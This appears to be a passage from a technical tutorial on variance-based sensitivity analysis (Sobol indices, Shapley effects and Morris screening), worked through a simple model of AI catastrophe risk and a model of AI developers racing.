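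The population in this model changes in discrete steps, and at growth rates above about 2 it swings above and below the limit instead of settling. The initial size then probably determines whether the population is high or low at the last step, whereas at lower growth rates it hardly matters. The growth rate therefore has little effect on the average result but a large effect on whether the initial size matters. By Sobol's theorem, an analyst who fixed the growth rate because of its low first-order index would make an error of at least 76% of the variance, whatever value the analyst chose.

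The growth rate has a high total index, but learning it alone would remove only about 3% of the variance on average. Learning it together with the initial size would remove much more. Someone who used the total index to decide what to research could therefore mistakenly choose to study the growth rate alone.

### Why the inputs must be independent

The variances of the terms in the decomposition add up to the total variance only if the inputs are independent. *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels* (Panin, 2019) formally defines independence as a joint probability distribution that is the product of a separate distribution for each input. If the trigger and the lag tend to be high together, learning one also reveals something about the other, so their effects overlap.

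To see how this distorts the indices, take as the output only the total delay, t + l, which has no interactions. With independent inputs, its variance is 150, and each input has first-order and total indices of 0.50. Now suppose that in half of cases a government that reacts late is equally slow to legislate, so the lag equals the trigger, and in the other half the two are still independent. Their correlation is then 0.5, and the variance of the delay rises to 225 because long triggers now often come with long lags.

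Learning the trigger now also gives information about the lag, and the first-order formula gives 0.75 for each input, so the two values sum to 1.5. The total-index formula gives 0.25 for each, because someone who already knows one input has less left to learn from the other. The total index is now smaller than the first-order index, which would be impossible with independent inputs, and neither number is a share of the variance in the original sense. Learning the trigger would still remove 75% of the variance on average, so the first-order formula is still useful for choosing research, but it no longer divides the variance into separate parts.

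This limitation matters for AI catastrophe models. For example, a government with enough staff and expertise to detect danger early probably also legislates faster. An analyst could model this common cause by adding an input for government competence and letting the trigger and the lag each depend on it, plus independent variation of their own. The indices then describe independent inputs, but the analyst has to estimate one more quantity.

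### Estimating the indices from model runs

For most models, nobody can calculate these averages by hand. The direct approach is to fix the strength at each of 1,000 values and run the model 1,000 times at each value with random triggers and lags, which takes a million runs for a single first-order index. Sobol' thought the definition of the indices was more or less evident and the main breakthrough was the method for estimating them with fewer runs. His method, now known as pick-freeze, avoids the 1,000 runs at each value by comparing pairs of runs that share some of their inputs.

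The first-order index of the strength can be computed from two runs with the same strength s but independent triggers and lags. At a given strength, each run averages 30s, so their product averages (30s)². Averaged over all strengths, the product is 300. Subtracting the squared mean, 15² = 225, gives a covariance of 75 between the two runs. This equals the variance of the strength's separate effect, which is the numerator of the first-order index. If the output depended on the strength alone, the two runs would be identical and their covariance would equal the full variance.

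The total index uses pairs of runs that share the same trigger and lag but have independently drawn strengths. Any difference between their outputs comes from the strength, alone or in combination with the trigger and the lag. Two independent draws from any distribution have an average squared difference of twice its variance, so half the average squared difference between the paired outputs is the average variance that remains when the trigger and the lag are fixed. This is 87.5, the numerator of the strength's total index.

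To obtain all these pairs efficiently, analysts draw two random tables of inputs, A and B, each with N rows and one column per input. For each input, they then copy A and replace that input's column with the one from B. The first two of the four Monte Carlo draws shown earlier can serve as one row of A and one row of B.

| Run | Trigger | Lag | Strength | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 0.8 | 36 |
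| B | 20 | 25 | 0.4 | 6 |
| A with the trigger from B | 20 | 9 | 0.8 | 24.8 |
| A with the lag from B | 6 | 25 | 0.8 | 23.2 |
| A with the strength from B | 6 | 9 | 0.4 | 18 |

The run with the strength from B differs from A only in its strength, and half the squared difference between their results is ½ × (36 − 18)² = 162. The same calculation gives about 63 for the trigger and 82 for the lag. Averaged over many rows, the figures for strength, trigger and lag approach 87.5, 25 and 25. The run with B's strength shares only that input with B, so the two can be used together to estimate the first-order index for strength. A common formula multiplies the result of B by the change from A, which gives 6 × (18 − 36) = −108 for this row. Its average over many rows approaches 75.

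Each row needs one run for A, one for B, and one for each of the k inputs, so the total is N × (k + 2) runs. The example model needs 5,000 runs with N = 1,000. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) notes that this design takes far fewer runs than the direct approach. It gives both indices for every input, but estimating the interactions of individual pairs takes additional runs. Puy and colleagues used 114,688 runs for the three inputs of the population model, with 8,192 rows and a design that used more runs per row and also measured each pair.

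Analysts have proposed many formulas for combining the runs. For total indices, Sobol' proved that the estimate from squared differences never has a larger variance than the one from products. In *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020) tested eight formulas on randomly generated functions with 3 to 100 inputs, also varying the sample size, the input distributions and the measure of accuracy. The squared-difference formula, which they attribute to Jansen, was among the best at both ranking inputs and recovering the true indices. In *Variance-based sensitivity analysis*, Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2020) found that designs with two base tables outperform those with more.

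### Errors, negative shares and convergence

An estimated index is uncertain because another random sample would give a different value. Gamboa, Janon and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical inference for Sobol pick freeze Monte Carlo method*, proved that the estimates follow a normal distribution around the true values when N is large, with errors inversely proportional to the square root of N. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many runs.

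For the example model, these errors can be calculated exactly if the variance of 125 is treated as known. With 1,000 rows of ordinary random numbers, the standard error for the strength is about 0.06 for the first-order index and 0.04 for the total index. An approximate 95% interval, two standard errors either side of the estimate, would typically be 0.47 to 0.73 for the first-order index and 0.63 to 0.77 for the total. These intervals overlap, and an analyst who didn't know the true values of 0.60 and 0.70 could not be confident from them that the strength interacts with anything.

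Sobol' suggested subtracting an approximate mean from every output before calculating products. In the example, subtracting 15 requires no additional runs and reduces the standard error of the first-order index from 0.06 to 0.04 for the strength and from 0.03 to 0.02 for the trigger. With the subtraction and 10,000 rows, the intervals for the strength's two indices no longer overlap.

Analysts of larger models usually estimate the errors by bootstrapping. They draw N rows at random, with replacement, from the existing N and recalculate the indices. They repeat this perhaps a thousand times and take the range of the middle 95% of the results as each index's confidence interval. This requires no new model runs. The errors of indices estimated from the same sample are related, so comparing their intervals by eye can mislead. Gamboa and colleagues derived the joint distribution of the estimates,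 which allows a formal test of whether one index exceeds another.

Some estimated indices are slightly negative, although a true share of variance cannot be. The first-order formula averages positive and negative products, such as the −108 in the single row above, so the average may fall below zero when the true index is small. With only 100 rows and no subtraction of the mean, the estimate for the trigger in the example would be negative about 8% of the time, even though the true index is 0.15. In the population model, the estimated interaction between the growth rate and the limit was −0.004, with an interval from −0.024 to 0.015, which is consistent with zero. A value such as −0.2 would suggest that the sample is far too small or that the program has an error.

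Sampling error can also make the estimated total index smaller than the corresponding first-order index, according to *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020). The usual formulas calculate the two from different pairs of runs and don't guarantee that the total index will be at least as large, as it should be in theory.

To check convergence, analysts can plot the indices as N grows and stop only when they have settled. Many use quasi-random numbers, which fill the input space more evenly than ordinary random numbers and usually make the indices converge faster. With one common type, the Sobol' sequence, they can also add points to an existing sample. Puy and colleagues recommend quasi-random numbers for models whose behaviour is unknown, although ordinary random numbers may give more accurate indices if interactions among many inputs are important.

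Another check adds a dummy input that has no effect on the output. Its true index is zero, so its estimated index shows the numerical error. Puy and colleagues applied this to a test function with eight inputs and exactly known indices, using 10,240 runs. The third input had an estimated total index of 0.035, with an interval from 0.030 to 0.039, but the dummy's estimated index was higher. They concluded that the input's influence could not be distinguished from error. The input does have a small effect in the function's formula, so the check can miss weak influences, which is acceptable when the purpose is to find the few inputs that dominate the spread.

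A model with exact solutions is also useful for testing the software. A program that analyses the long window should return first-order indices close to 0.60, 0.15 and 0.15 before anyone trusts its results on models that nobody can solve by hand.

### When there are too few runs

Pick-freeze requires the analyst to choose the inputs of every run, so, as *Sensitivity analysis from a single input/output sample* (2023) points out, it cannot use earlier runs. An ordinary Monte Carlo sample is still enough to approximate first-order indices. For the long window, the analyst could sort the runs by strength, divide them into ten equal bands, and average R within each band. With a large sample, the averages would run from 1.5 to 28.5 months in steps of 3, with a variance of 74.25, close to the exact value of 75. Newer estimators, including those in *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026), use the ranks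 of the runs instead of bands. After sorting by strength, neighbouring runs have nearly the same strength but unrelated triggers and lags, so they can stand in for a pick-freeze pair.

Total indices are harder to estimate this way, because the analyst needs runs that nearly agree on every input except one, and such runs are rare in a random sample with many inputs. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) covers only first-order indices because methods for total indices need far more samples. An analyst working from an existing sample can therefore identify the input most worth learning about, but can seldom tell which inputs can safely be held constant.

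For slow models, another option is to fit a metamodel, a fast approximation of the original, to a limited number of runs and calculate the indices from the approximation. Panin notes that this adds approximation error to the sampling error, and that a good overall fit doesn't necessarily give accurate indices. A smooth approximation would be risky for the short window, because R is exactly zero in half of all cases and rises from zero along a sharp edge.

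## Interaction between trigger, lag and strength

In the short window, half of all responses come too late. A full-strength response with a trigger in month 20 and a lag of 15 months takes effect in month 35, five months after the window closes, so it does not lower the hazard within the window. An immediate response with zero strength does not lower it either. A response lowers the hazard only if its strength is above zero and it takes effect before the window closes, so the effect of trigger, lag and strength each depends on the other two. This is why strength had no bar in the short window's tornado diagram.

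Strength interacts with both the trigger and the lag in both windows, but the trigger and the lag interact with each other only in the short window, which closes at month 30. Suppose the trigger and the lag are both 20 months, so the response starts at month 40. Cutting either one to 10 months moves the start to month 30, which still leaves the response no time to work. Cutting both to 10 months gives it 10 months. In the long window, each cut alone would add 10 months, and the two together would add 20.

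### The short window by hand

Let M be the time left after the response takes effect, so that

M = max(0, 30 − t − l) and R = s × M.

At a given trigger month t, the response arrives in time with probability (30 − t)/30, and when it does, it has on average (30 − t)/2 months left. The average of M is therefore (30 − t)²/60, which is 15 months for a trigger in month 0, 3.75 in month 15, and 0 in month 30. The average of M over all triggers is 5 months.

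The variance of this curve measures the effect of the trigger on M. The fourth power of a uniform quantity between 0 and 30 has a mean of 30⁴/5 = 162,000. Dividing by 60² gives the curve's mean square, 45, and subtracting the squared mean, 5², leaves a variance of 20. The lag contributes the same amount. M² has a mean of 75, so the total variance of M is 75 − 25 = 50. The remaining 10 must come from the interaction between the trigger and the lag.

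Including the strength s gives R = ½M + (s − ½)M. The first term doesn't depend on s, so it contributes each component of M's variance multiplied by (½)², or 1/4. The second term contributes each component multiplied by 1/12, the variance of s, plus 1/12 times 25, the squared mean of M.

| Term | Variance | Share, short window | Share, long window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 25/12 = 2.08 | 1/9 (0.11) | 0.60 |
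| Trigger | 20/4 = 5 | 4/15 (0.27) | 0.15 |
| Lag | 20/4 = 5 | 4/15 (0.27) | 0.15 |
| Trigger and lag | 10/4 = 2.5 | 2/15 (0.13) | 0 |
| Strength and trigger | 20/12 = 1.67 | 4/45 (0.09) | 0.05 |
| Strength and lag | 20/12 = 1.67 | 4/45 (0.09) | 0.05 |
| All three | 10/12 = 0.83 | 2/45 (0.04) | 0 |
| Sum | 18.75 | 1 | 1 |

The second-order index of a pair of inputs is the share of the variance due to their interaction, and the third-order index is the share due to the interaction of all three. Interactions account for 16/45 (36%) of the variance, compared with 10% in the long window.

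The third-order index is above zero because the trigger and the lag interact more when the response is strong, as there is then more to lose by missing the deadline. *Sobol’ Indices* (Owen, 2016) gives a formula that works even when the terms can't be written out. It starts with the share of the variance removed by learning all three inputs, subtracts the shares for the three pairs, and adds back the shares for the three single inputs. Learning the trigger and the lag removes 67%, and learning the strength with either of them removes 47%. The third-order index is therefore 100 − 67 − 47 − 47 + 11 + 27 + 27, or 4%.

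Adding up every term that contains an input gives its total index.

| Input | First-order index | Total index | Part due to interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 1/9 (0.11) | 1/3 (0.33) | 2/9 (0.22) |
| Trigger | 4/15 (0.27) | 8/15 (0.53) | 4/15 (0.27) |
| Lag | 4/15 (0.27) | 8/15 (0.53) | 4/15 (0.27) |

Strength ranked first on both indices in the long window and ranks last on both here. Its distribution is the same in the two versions. The hazard h differs between them, but R doesn't depend on h, so the shorter window alone reverses the ranking.

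This happens because the time left is much more uncertain relative to its mean in the short window. When two independent quantities are multiplied, each one's first-order index is proportional to the square of the ratio of its standard deviation to its mean. For the strength, this ratio is 0.58 in both versions. For the time left, it is 0.41 in the long window (mean 30 months, standard deviation 12.2) and 1.41 in the short window (mean 5 months, standard deviation 7.1). After squaring, the strength explains twice as much variance as the time left in the long window and one-sixth as much in the short one.

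Between the two versions, the strength and the trigger have equal first-order indices when the window lasts about 41 months. An analyst who doesn't know whether the window is closer to three years or four therefore can't tell which parameter ranks higher.

### Three ways to misread the indices

Adding first-order indices understates how much variance a joint research project would remove. The indices for the trigger and the lag sum to 53%, but learning both would remove 67% of the variance because it would also resolve their interaction. Rescaling the three first-order indices to sum to 100% would give the strength 17%, which is neither the 11% that learning it first would remove nor the 33% that would remain if it were the only unknown.

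It is also a mistake to drop an input because its first-order index is small. The strength has an index of only 0.11, but fixing it at 0.5 cuts the variance by a third and keeps R from exceeding 15 months, so the catastrophe probability never falls below 26%. In the full model, about 3% of draws fall below that, and an immediate response at full strength brings the probability to zero. The simplified model would lead a reader to believe that no response could do better than 26%, although that limit results from the analyst's decision to fix the strength.

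A third mistake is to name one dominant parameter when two act together. The trigger and the lag have identical indices in the example, but in estimates from a random sample one of them will come out slightly ahead by chance. Even with perfect estimates, the trigger alone does not adequately explain the spread. One-third of the variance of R comes from whether the response takes effect before the window closes, which depends on both the trigger and the lag. If the trigger is in month 15, for example, the response is still equally likely to take effect in time or too late.

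Analysts can avoid this by treating the total delay, t + l, as one input. The total delay has a first-order index of 0.67 and a total index of 0.89, compared with 0.11 and 0.33 for the strength. These indices describe the short window better than naming a single most important parameter would.

Ranking inputs by first-order index can be misleading when they interact. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) studies the formula X₁ + X₂ × X₃. If the three inputs are independent, with means of zero and variances of one, X₁ has a first-order index of 0.5 and the other two have indices of zero. But the product of X₂ and X₃ accounts for the other half of the variance, and all three inputs have a total index of 0.5.

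### Attribution that depends on the order

Researchers meet the same difficulty when they divide the difference between two scenarios among its causes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026), a companion to the paper on development deadlines, does this for three competing AI developers. Each chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Slower research leaves more time to learn about safety, and a catastrophe at any one developer ruins all three.

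Two forces make the developers go faster than they would under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff. One is a contest for commercial leadership, which a developer is more likely to win if it gets there earlier. The other is what Gan calls the hazard externality, meaning that each developer bears only a third of the hazard its own speed adds. Gan measures the combined pressure of the two forces by a hurdle, the cut in cumulative hazard that would persuade a developer to accept one more month of delay.

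| Forces at work | Hurdle, per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

The gap between racing and the common rule is 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. Removing the hazard externality first lowers it to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap.

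All three percentages are correct results of the same model. They differ because the contest and the externality multiply each other, much as the strength and the time left do. The contest adds 2.5 points to the hurdle when each developer counts all the hazard it creates, and 7.5 points when each counts a third, because a developer that ignores two-thirds of the harm gives three times the relative weight to every private gain from speed. Removing either the contest or the externality alone would therefore also remove much of the other's effect, which is why the separate reductions of 63 and 42 points add up to 105 points, although the whole gap is only 69.

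These percentages describe differences between scenarios, not shares of variance, because Gan switches each force fully on or off and draws nothing from a probability distribution. Like the hazard h in the example model, the contest would add nothing to the spread of a risk estimate if everyone knew its exact effect, but it would still explain 65% of the gap on average.

Even the average depends on assumed numbers. Gan's 75% for a full-speed race comes from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and Gan presents the whole calibration as an illustration. When Gan refits the model to a 25% probability, the contest explains 69% of the gap if it is counted first, 20% if it is counted second, and 44% on average, so the externality has the larger average share. Competition for the prize is therefore the main cause of the risk in this model only if the danger is near the upper end of the range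 Gan considers.

### Shapley effects

Averaging over every order is a general method for dividing up a joint result. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing a team's earnings among its members. Owen's slides give the example of three people who could each earn 4 million Swiss francs alone. A and B together could earn 9 million, A and C 10 million, B and C 11 million, and all three 15 million. They can join the team in six orders. A adds 4 million in the two orders where A joins first and the two where A joins last, 5 million when joining after B alone, and 6 million after C alone. The average is 4.5 million, and the same calculation gives B 5 million and C 5.5 million.

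In 2014, the Stanford statistician Owen applied this rule to variance. The inputs are the team, and a group's value is the share of the output's variance that learning its inputs would remove. *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* later named the resulting shares Shapley effects. In the short window, these effects come from the following gains.

| Inputs already known | Gain from learning the strength | Gain from learning the trigger |
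|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 27% |
| One other | 20% | 36% after the strength, 40% after the lag |
| Both others | 33% | 53% |
| Average over the six orders | 21% | 39% |

The lag has the same gains as the trigger, so the Shapley effects are 21% for the strength and 39% each for the trigger and the lag. Owen also derived a shorter calculation for independent inputs, in which each input's Shapley effect is its first-order index plus an equal share of every interaction it belongs to. For the strength, this is 1/9 plus half of each 4/45 pairwise interaction and a third of the 2/45 three-way interaction, which equals 29/135, or 21%. In the long window, the Shapley effects are 65% for the strength and 17.5% for each timing input.

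The argument for this rule is based on four conditions that Owen and Prieur (2016) call very compelling in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*. The shares must add up to the whole. Two inputs that contribute equally to every group must get equal shares, and an input that never contributes must get nothing. If two results are added together, their shares must add too. Shapley proved that only this rule meets all four conditions.

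Shapley effects are never negative and sum to 100%, which is useful for someone who has to report a single percentage for each input. In the short window, by contrast, the first-order indices sum to 64% and the total indices to 140%. Shapley effects keep both properties when the inputs are correlated, which is much of the reason for the interest in them.

Shapley effects can also take little computation. With independent inputs, each input's Shapley effect lies between its first-order and total indices, so a Sobol analysis is sometimes enough to rank the inputs. In the long window, the effect of strength must lie between 0.60 and 0.70 and that of the trigger between 0.15 and 0.20, so strength ranks higher. In the short window, the ranges are 0.11 to 0.33 for strength and 0.27 to 0.53 for the trigger. These overlap, so the analyst has to calculate the effects. With three inputs, this takes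 no additional model runs, because the share of variance explained by any pair is 1 minus the total index of the remaining input.

The number of groups whose gains analysts need doubles with each input added. *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* proposes a Monte Carlo algorithm to keep the computation manageable. Mazo and Tournier (2024), in *An inference method for global sensitivity analysis*, use the fact that Sobol indices and Shapley effects are both weighted sums of the total indices of groups. Their method estimates interactions of every order, with their uncertainty, from one Monte Carlo sample. They note that interactions have been studied far less than the indices of single inputs.

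### What an equal split hides

The Shapley effect of the strength in the short window is 21%, but a study of the strength alone would remove only 11% of the variance. The other 10 points are the strength's share of interactions, which a researcher can resolve only by learning about timing too. In a model with no interactions, the strength could have the same 21% Shapley effect, and the study would remove all 21%. Because the Shapley effect can be the same in both cases, Iooss and Prieur conclude that Shapley effects don't precisely identify which input to learn first. The first-order index does, because it measures the variance that learning one input alone would remove.

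Iooss and Prieur consider Shapley effects suitable for deciding which inputs to fix, since an input with an effect near zero matters neither alone nor through interactions. This is safest with few inputs, because Shapley effects split an interaction's variance equally among the inputs involved. If 20 inputs interact, one with a Shapley effect of 1% could in principle have a total index of 20%. That would take an extreme model, but the total index avoids the problem by counting the interaction's full variance for each input.

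An equal split also hides the interactions. In the formula X₁ + X₂ × X₃, the Shapley effects are 50%, 25% and 25%, which doesn't show that X₂ and X₃ are worth learning only together. *A Shapley–Owen Index for Interaction Quantification* (Rabitti and Borgonovo) extends the Shapley approach from single inputs to interactions. With three independent inputs, the index for a pair is its second-order index plus half of the third-order index. In the short window, this gives 16% for the trigger and the lag, and 11% for the strength with either of them. Reporting these indices beside the Shapley effects would show much of what the equal split hides.

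Shapley's rule is often called fair, which has a clear meaning when three people divide their earnings but a less clear one when the shares go to a model's inputs. *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis* (2024) states that a Shapley effect is an input's fair contribution if one imposes the axioms. Nothing in the model implies that the strength should get exactly a third of the three-way interaction, and its share depends on how the analyst counts the inputs. If the analyst combines the trigger and the lag into a single delay, the strength receives half of that interaction, and its Shapley effect rises from 21.5% to 22.2%. The change is small here because the three-way interaction is small.

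The result also depends on which quantity the analyst divides. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) distinguish several, from a single change in a model's prediction to the variance or the whole distribution of its output. In Gan's scenarios, for example, if the analyst divides the gap in cumulative hazard instead of the gap in probability, the contest explains about 95% of the gap when it goes first, 26% when it goes second, and 60% on average, compared with Gan's 65%.

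Sometimes the parameters can realistically be learned in only one order. Researchers could study the lag now, from the history of past laws, but they would learn the trigger only when a warning came, and the strength only after the response had been in force for some time. In that order, learning the lag would remove 27% of the variance in the short window, the trigger another 40%, and the strength the last 33%. The lag's Shapley effect is higher, at 39%, because it averages over all orders, so a government that funds a study of the lag today should expect it to remove 27% of the variance.

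## Morris screening for models with many inputs

Computing Sobol indices for a model with 20 uncertain inputs takes thousands of runs, which is impractical when each run takes an hour. Often the modeller first needs only a list of the inputs that can safely be fixed. Analysts call this step screening. According to *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), the most widely used screening method is still the one Morris proposed in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments* (1991).

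Morris repeated the one-at-a-time analysis from many random starting points and averaged the results. The results therefore don't depend on a single baseline, unlike the tornado diagrams, whose ranking reversed when the baseline changed. The method does not require that only a few inputs matter, or that raising an input always moves the output in the same direction.

### One trajectory by hand

The analyst first rescales every input to run from 0 to 1 and restricts it to a few evenly spaced levels. With four levels, the strength can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and the trigger and the lag can be 0, 10, 20 or 30 months. The usual step is then 2/3 of the range, or 20 months for the timing inputs, so a trigger can move only between months 0 and 20 or between months 10 and 30. This pairing means the steps use all four levels equally often. If an input is not uniformly distributed, the levels stand for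 percentiles of its distribution.

A trajectory starts at a random point of this grid and changes one input per step, in random order, until each input has moved once. Each step gives an elementary effect, the change in the output divided by the size of the step:

EE = (output after the step − output before it) / Δ

Here Δ is 2/3 for an upward step and −2/3 for a downward step. The following trajectory uses the long window, where R = s × (60 − t − l).

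| Step | Strength | Trigger | Lag | R | Elementary effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 20 | 10 | 30 | |
| Trigger from 20 to 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 20 / (−2/3) = −30 |
| Strength from 1 to 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 10 | 16.7 | −33.3 / (−2/3) = 50 |
| Lag from 10 to 30 | 1/3 | 0 | 30 | 10 | −6.7 / (2/3) = −10 |

The trigger and the lag have the same role in the model, but their effects here are −30 and −10 because the trigger moved while the response was at full strength and the lag moved after the strength had fallen to a third. One trajectory is therefore no better than one tornado diagram, and the analyst needs several trajectories.

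With k inputs, a trajectory takes k + 1 runs, because every run except the first and last is used to compute two effects. An analysis with r trajectories therefore takes r × (k + 1) runs. Saltelli, Ratto and colleagues (2008), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis. The Primer*, compare this with a design that uses a separate pair of runs for every effect, which would take 2 × r × k runs. For 20 inputs and 10 trajectories, the trajectory design takes 210 runs and the separate pairs take 400.

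### Mean, absolute mean and standard deviation

Morris summarized the r elementary effects of each input by their mean, μ, which measures the input's overall influence, and their standard deviation, σ, which measures how much the input's effect changes from one starting point to another. Analysts now add a third measure, μ*, the mean of the effects' absolute values.

In the long window, the elementary effect of the strength is always the time left, 60 − t − l, and that of the trigger or the lag is always −30 × s. If an analyst ran very many trajectories, with starting points drawn uniformly from the whole ranges instead of from four levels, the measures would approach these values, in months:

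| Input | Mean | Absolute mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 30 | 30 | 12.2 |
| Trigger | −15 | 15 | 8.7 |
| Lag | −15 | 15 | 8.7 |

The four-level grid gives the same means but larger standard deviations, 15.8 months for the strength and 11.2 for the trigger, because half of its points lie at the ends of the ranges. With ten trajectories on the grid, the standard errors of the absolute means are 5 and 3.5 months, small enough to rank the strength above the trigger about 99 times in 100. *Time-varying sensitivity analysis for mixing in chaotic flows* (2025) notes that the errors shrink with the square root of the number of trajectories. The errors of Sobol indices shrink in the same way with the number of rows.

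The absolute mean ranks inputs but does not divide the variance among them. The strength's absolute mean is twice the trigger's, while its total index, which includes interactions, is 3.5 times as large. In this model, the variances can be calculated exactly from the Morris measures because R is linear in each input when the other two are fixed. The squared mean divided by 12 is the variance from an input's separate effect (900/12 = 75 for the strength), and the squared standard deviation divided by 12 is the variance from its interactions (150/12 = 12.5).

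In most models, a large standard deviation is harder to interpret, because it can come from an interaction or from curvature, which means that the input's effect depends on its own value. The trigger's standard deviation of 8.7 months in the long window comes entirely from its interaction with the strength. But suppose that the response removed 15 × (1 − x)² months, where x is the trigger scaled from 0 to 1, and that nothing else affected R. Small steps from random starting points would again give a mean of −15 and a standard deviation of 8.7, although this model has no interactions. An analyst who saw only these two numbers could not tell the models apart, and so would not know whether to study the trigger alone or together with the strength.

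### Effects of opposite sign

Morris's original mean can miss an important input. Suppose again that the strength runs from −1 to 1, so that an earlier trigger does as much harm as good on average. If the starting points are drawn uniformly, the trigger's elementary effects average to zero, even though their typical size is still 15 months.

Morris advised reading the mean together with the standard deviation, which would be large in this case (17.3 months). This is awkward for a model with dozens of inputs and several outputs, since each output needs its own plot. *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models* (Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli, 2007) therefore introduced the absolute mean, which can rank the inputs on its own. The original mean is still useful and requires no further runs. If the two means are equal in size, the input always moves the output in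 the same direction, and the sign of the original mean gives that direction.

Campolongo and colleagues tested the absolute mean on a function with 12 inputs, designed so that the positive and negative effects of each input cancel. The original mean was close to zero for most inputs. The absolute mean, computed from 130 runs, ranked the inputs in much the same order as their exact total indices. On Morris's 20-input function, absolute means from 210 runs were roughly proportional to total indices estimated from 21,504 runs.

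Their test on a real model is more convincing, because nobody had designed the model to suit the method. The model simulated the chemistry of a sulphur gas that ocean plankton release, with 56 uncertain inputs and five outputs, and each run took one to five minutes. They screened it in 570 runs and identified the 14 inputs with the least influence. A separate variance-based analysis then showed that these 14 together accounted for less than 1% of the variance of every output. This confirms that the discarded inputs were unimportant, but it does not check how the screening ranked the other 42.

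They also used the absolute mean for groups of inputs, moving every member of a group in one step. A model with 200 inputs in 20 groups would need 210 runs instead of 2,010. However, grouping doesn't measure the effect of each member separately, and it can rank groups incorrectly when their importance is similar. In one test with three groups of similar importance, the group with the second-highest total index had the lowest absolute mean.

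### Trajectories that miss the effect

Screening can fail with the short window, where half of all responses come too late. For example, a trajectory might start with a trigger in month 30, a lag of 10 months and a strength of 1/3, so the response takes effect in month 40. Raising the strength to 1 changes nothing. Lengthening the lag to 30 months delays the response to month 60, and moving the trigger to month 10 brings it back to month 40. The response comes too late in all four runs, so R is always zero and so is every elementary effect from this trajectory.

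About 29% of trajectories on the four-level grid give only zeros in this way. Ten trajectories will almost never all do so, but the zeros still make the ranking less reliable. As trajectories are added, the absolute means on this grid approach 6.25 months for the strength and 7.5 months each for the trigger and the lag. This order agrees with the total indices, but with ten trajectories the standard errors are about 3 months, more than twice the 1.25-month gap, so the order an analyst finds is close to chance.

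Morris screening is more likely to miss an effect that occupies a smaller part of the input space. If the window closed after only 10 months, a response would arrive in time in about 6% of random draws, though an immediate response at full strength would still remove the entire hazard. With ten trajectories, R would be zero in all 40 runs about 18% of the time, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that society's response had no effect on the risk.

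Some precautions reduce this danger:

- The analyst can generate 500 to 1,000 candidate trajectories and run the model only on the ten that lie farthest apart. Campolongo and colleagues recommend this, and it takes no more runs of the model.
- An adaptive version of the method, which *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* describes, adds runs only for inputs that look unimportant, where a wrong classification would do the most harm.
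- One run with every input at its favourable end would reveal the effect in the 10-month example immediately, since R would be 10 instead of 0. This works only if the analyst already knows which end is favourable.

Using more trajectories also helps. Morris used three and four in his examples, according to mogp-emulator's *Procedure*, a guide to the method. Later work mentions 10 to 50, and the guide advises against fewer than 10 for models with more than about 10 inputs. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026), which examines a simulator of human physiology, uses 20 trajectories for seven inputs, or 160 runs per analysis. It discards an elementary effect if the simulator flagged a problem in either of its two runs, so one bad run removes at most two effects.

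### When to screen first

The following table compares the number of runs with the N × (k + 2) of a standard Sobol analysis.

| Inputs | Morris, 10 trajectories | Sobol indices, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 5,000 |
| 12 | 130 | 14,000 |
| 20 | 210 | 22,000 |
| 56 | 570 | 58,000 |

For a model with 20 inputs that takes an hour per run on one computer, the screening takes about nine days and the Sobol analysis two and a half years. The usual plan is to screen first, then run the Sobol analysis only on the inputs that appear important. If five inputs remain, the second stage takes 7,000 runs, about a third of the full analysis. The saving is worthwhile only if the fifteen inputs held fixed are unimportant.

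Screening also makes sense when a model has too many inputs for experts to supply a careful distribution for each. The analyst can use rough ranges for the screening and ask the experts only about the inputs that matter. But if the rough ranges are too narrow, an important input can look unimportant.

Many estimates of AI risk don't need screening. Carlsmith's, for example, multiplies the probabilities of six premises, which a computer can do thousands of times in well under a second. Screening before a Sobol analysis of such a model would save almost no time and could lead the analyst to drop an input that matters. It becomes worthwhile for slow simulations, such as those of many developers, governments and AI systems that react to one another month by month.

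Saltelli (2007), in *Screening active inputs in factor-rich models*, argued that even Morris's design wastes runs because it uses each one for at most two effects. His alternative also compares runs in which every input except one has changed. For 15 inputs, it takes 36 runs, against 160 for ten ordinary Morris trajectories. But one set of 36 may not be enough, and five repetitions would take 180 runs, more than the ordinary design. Saltelli, Campolongo and Cariboni (2009), in *Screening important inputs in models with strong interaction properties*, presented a later version that lets analysts reuse the screening runs to estimate variance-based indices if the sample is large enough.

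### Substitute models and draws already made

Analysts can also save model runs by fitting a metamodel, also called a substitute model or emulator. Panin divides the work into four steps: choosing the input combinations, running the original model on them, fitting the metamodel and checking its accuracy, and calculating the Sobol indices from the metamodel.

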